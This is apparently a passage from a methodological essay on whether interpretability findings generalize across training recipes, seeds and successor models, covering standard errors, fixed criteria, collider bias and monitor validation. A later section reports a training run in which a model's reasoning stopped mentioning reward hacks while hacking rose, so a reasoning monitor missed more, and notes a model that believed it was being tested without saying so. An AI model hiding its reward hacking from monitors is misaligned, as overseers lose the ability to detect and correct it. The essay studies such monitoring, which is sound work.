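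For a claim about recipes in general, the sample size is the number of recipes, which is three. The overall mean is 0.70, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.01/3}$, or about 0.058, eight times the standard error for recipe A. The 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.95. If the team treated all fifteen networks as independent, it would get a standard error of 0.022 and be much too confident.

Three recipes also give only a rough idea of how much recipes vary. The estimated standard deviation between them is 0.10, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.63, and a score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation as large as 0.63. Such an interval also assumes that the recipes were drawn at random from a normally distributed population, and these were not. The team should therefore publish the three means and say which recipes they come from. The 98% describes those three recipes,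 and a different three might give a very different figure.

With the same fifteen networks, the team could instead have trained five recipes with three seeds each. If the variances stayed the same, the standard error of the overall mean would fall from 0.058 to 0.045. Doubling the number of seeds for the original three recipes would hardly lower it from 0.058. But with only one seed per recipe, the team couldn't separate the effect of a recipe from the effect of a seed. Several seeds per recipe would also show whether results vary more under one recipe than another, as Bali and colleagues found for Adam and AdamW.

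Repeated tool runs on the same network also make it possible to separate the tool's variance from the seeds'. Suppose each score is the average of four tool runs, and single runs on one network have a standard deviation of 0.02. The tool then contributes $0.02^2/4 = 0.0001$ to each score's variance, which is 40% of the 0.00025 that seemed to come from the seeds. This makes little difference to the comparison between recipes here, but a team studying seed variation would have overestimated that variation considerably.

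### Fix the criterion before training

If the team needs a yes-or-no answer, it has to choose a score above which a network counts as having the circuit. All fifteen networks count with a threshold of 0.55, ten with 0.65, and only the five from recipe A with 0.75. A team that chooses the threshold after seeing the scores can use the same data to report that the circuit is universal, common or specific to one recipe.

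The team should therefore write down the following before it trains the main set of networks:

- the level of description at which it will compare mechanisms, and the score it will use
- the threshold, or the smallest difference that would change its conclusion
- the tool's settings and the number of tool runs per network
- the rule for excluding a network that failed to train

The last item matters because it's tempting to exclude a network whose circuit looks odd. A rule based on the loss curve or sorting accuracy doesn't depend on the circuit, though a strict accuracy cutoff can cause other problems (see the next part). It also helps if whoever runs the tool doesn't know which recipe produced each network, especially if using the tool requires judgement, such as naming what a head does.

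The team could also test the criterion by training a few transformers with an extra loss term that pushes them toward another sorting method. If these models meet the criterion for having the two-part circuit, the criterion is too lenient to support a claim that every recipe produces the circuit.

### Match behaviour with care

Suppose networks trained with one recipe sort 99% of lists correctly and networks trained with another sort 90%. A difference in their circuits might only reflect the difference in accuracy. Researchers can rule this out with behavioural matching, which means tuning or selecting networks until both groups perform equally well and then comparing their internals.

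However, performance is itself a result of training, so selecting networks by performance can create a difference between recipes that have the same effect on the circuit. In another invented case, recipe A gives an average accuracy of 90% and recipe B gives 80%, and a lucky or unlucky seed moves a network up or down by 5 points. Each point gained through luck also raises the circuit score by 0.02. Apart from luck, both recipes give a circuit score of 0.70.

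To match the groups, the team keeps only the networks with 85% accuracy. The ones from recipe A had unlucky seeds and have a circuit score of 0.60, while the ones from recipe B had lucky seeds and have a score of 0.80. The matched comparison therefore shows a difference of 0.20, though a comparison of all the networks would have correctly shown none. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. It arises here because both the recipe and the luck of the seed affect accuracy.

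Retuning avoids throwing networks away, but the networks then also differ in their retuned settings, as the matched model organisms did. Szablewski and colleagues also matched each quirk at only one strength. *The Model Organism Lottery* proposes future work that trains each quirk at several matched levels to isolate the effect of strength.

The same idea works for the sorting circuit. The team can train networks with both recipes for the same set of durations, using several seeds at each, and plot average circuit score against average accuracy without dropping any network for being lucky or unlucky. If the two curves coincide, differences in accuracy are enough to explain the differences in circuit score. If one curve is higher at every level of accuracy, something else about the recipe matters. The two recipes' ranges of accuracy need to overlap, because the plot can't compare them at a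 level that only one reaches.

Matching can also remove part of the effect the team wants to study. Weight decay might change the circuit by making the network more accurate, in which case comparing equally accurate networks would hide the change. The unmatched comparison is more relevant to someone choosing a recipe, since it includes all the effects of that choice. The matched comparison is more relevant to an auditor who wants to know whether two models that behave alike are equally easy to inspect. Researchers should report both if they can.

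### When retraining costs too much

Few teams can train forty large language models. The substitute that needs the least compute is a public set of models that differ only in their seeds. Trott ran the whole analysis of previous-token heads on a 2022 Mac laptop, because the Pythia seeds and their checkpoints were already available. On average, the curves of previous-token attention over training had a correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. The correlation between seeds is the baseline for judging the correlation between sizes, and a study with one seed per size would have lacked it. But the Pythia seeds can't show how a different training recipe would change the results.

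An open training pipeline lets researchers change one thing and rerun one stage. OLMo 2's data and entire training process are public, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat its preference stage with altered data. Rerunning a late stage doesn't show the effects of choices that act earlier. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be harder to detect, but they didn't test this.

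Small networks take little enough compute to train that a wide sweep is practical. A team could train a hundred tiny transformers under twenty recipes, find the two recipes whose circuits differ most, and train a few larger models with only those two. The larger models are still necessary because a sweep limited to the smallest ones could miss some effects. For example, the effect of weight decay on the stability of attention heads was small in the shallowest models with MLPs.

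A team testing a tool may need only fine-tuned variants. Szablewski and colleagues released all their organisms and students, along with the training data and code, so anyone can test a new tool on many fine-tuning recipes without training anything. But the organisms come from just two base models, so a tool that works on all of them might still fail on a model with different pretraining.

If none of these is possible, the team can make a narrower claim. Trott considers the objection that generalization is too hard to study because most models come without extra seeds or intermediate checkpoints, and replies that the question is no less important. Trott adds that a study needn't cover everything. For example, checking whether a head is always in the same layer takes several seeds but no intermediate checkpoints. A paper that describes a circuit in five training runs of one recipe can be sound,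 provided it isn't titled as a finding about transformers in general.

### Does only the deployed model matter?

For an audit that nobody will use again, a company only needs to understand the network that its customers use, not the other thirty-nine that it will never release. But a company that has built a working monitor will probably want to keep it for the next model, whose training recipe will differ, sometimes in ways that nobody intended.

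*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. A reward hack earns the training reward without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

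Suppose a monitor reads the model's reasoning and catches every hack mentioned there, but no others. It catches 88.8% of hacks at the start of training and 63.6% by the end. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks, there are 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The monitor's alarms fall from about 89 to 80 while the hacks it misses rise from 11 to 46, so anyone who tracked only the alarms would think the model had improved.

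The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. There is still fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, since mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without visible reasoning.

Monitors that read a model's activations depend on the model, though not on what it writes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that tools for translating internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Part of the motivation is that newer models can be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning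 is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The natural language autoencoder is a tool of this general kind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. Both start as copies of the model under study, so a successor model with different activations would normally need a new pair.

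The new pair would also need its own checks, because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful to the model's computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it helped reveal that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. They confirmed such findings with other methods. Successful checks on one model are encouraging for the next, but they don't measure how often the next model's descriptions will be wrong.

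Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) offers the most optimistic evidence on this point. Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, found a direction in activation space that accompanies reward hacking by averaging activations over simple synthetic code examples. It reports that its probes catch hacks that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they generalize well beyond their training data, which is useful for monitoring unfamiliar tasks. Transferring a probe to a successor model is harder, because retraining can rearrange the activations and leave the old direction with another meaning or none. If the successor is only lightly fine-tuned, the old probe may still work, and testing it first takes little effort.

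Checking a monitor on a new model can be a small project. If the monitor catches all 29 of 29 independent test cases, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of cases like them, since a monitor with a lower rate would pass with a probability below $0.9^{29}$, or about 5%. The team also has to count false alarms on ordinary use and probably reset the alarm threshold. The result depends on the kind of cases, as the model organisms showed, so 29 hacks planted with one fine-tuning recipe would be a poor test.

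### What to report

A good report gives the score, recipe and seed of every network, including those the team excluded, so that readers can redo the comparison with another criterion. For the example with three recipes, instead of saying only that "transformers sort with a two-part circuit", the abstract could state that the circuit kept 80%, 70% and 60% of the networks' accuracy under three named recipes, with five seeds each and the same training data.

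For circuits, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends reporting the average overlap between repeated searches and how much the circuit's error varies. It also recommends changing the strength or type of corruption, and disclosing when a mechanism appears only with particular tool settings. These are sensible defaults, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap score counts all connections equally, so a circuit with a stable core can look unstable if its peripheral connections vary. Reporting how often each connection recurs would reveal the core.

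The table lists the minimum controls and disclosures for each scope. Each of the first four scopes also needs everything listed for the narrower ones. "Published" marks a recommendation by the researchers named, and "inferred" marks a judgement based on the experiments. The suggested numbers of seeds and recipes are inferred.

| What the claim covers | Minimum control or disclosure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
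| This model | Repeat the circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets, and report the overlap and the variation in error | Published: Méloux and colleagues |
| This model | Give all tool settings, and say if the finding depends on them | Published: Méloux and colleagues |
| This model | Name the exact version, and run the tool on a randomly initialized network | Inferred |
| This recipe | Train at least five seeds, and report every network's score | Inferred |
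| This recipe | List the data, augmentation, objective, optimizer, learning rate, duration, and the form, strength and reach of weight decay | Inferred |
| This architecture | Cross at least two recipe factors, with several seeds for each combination | Inferred |
| This architecture | Report variation between recipes separately from variation between seeds | Inferred |
| Any network that learns the task | Test several architectures under several recipes, look for a counterexample, and explain why the task should lead to the mechanism | Inferred |
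| A tool's success at finding planted behaviours | Vary the training objective, data mixture and base model, and include students of DPO-trained teachers | Published: Szablewski and colleagues |
| A tool's success at finding planted behaviours | Match how strongly the models show the behaviour, and report the rates | Published: Szablewski and colleagues |
| A tool's success at finding planted behaviours | Report which settings the team changed to achieve the match | Inferred |
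| A monitor on a successor model | Measure missed cases and false alarms again before relying on it | Inferred |
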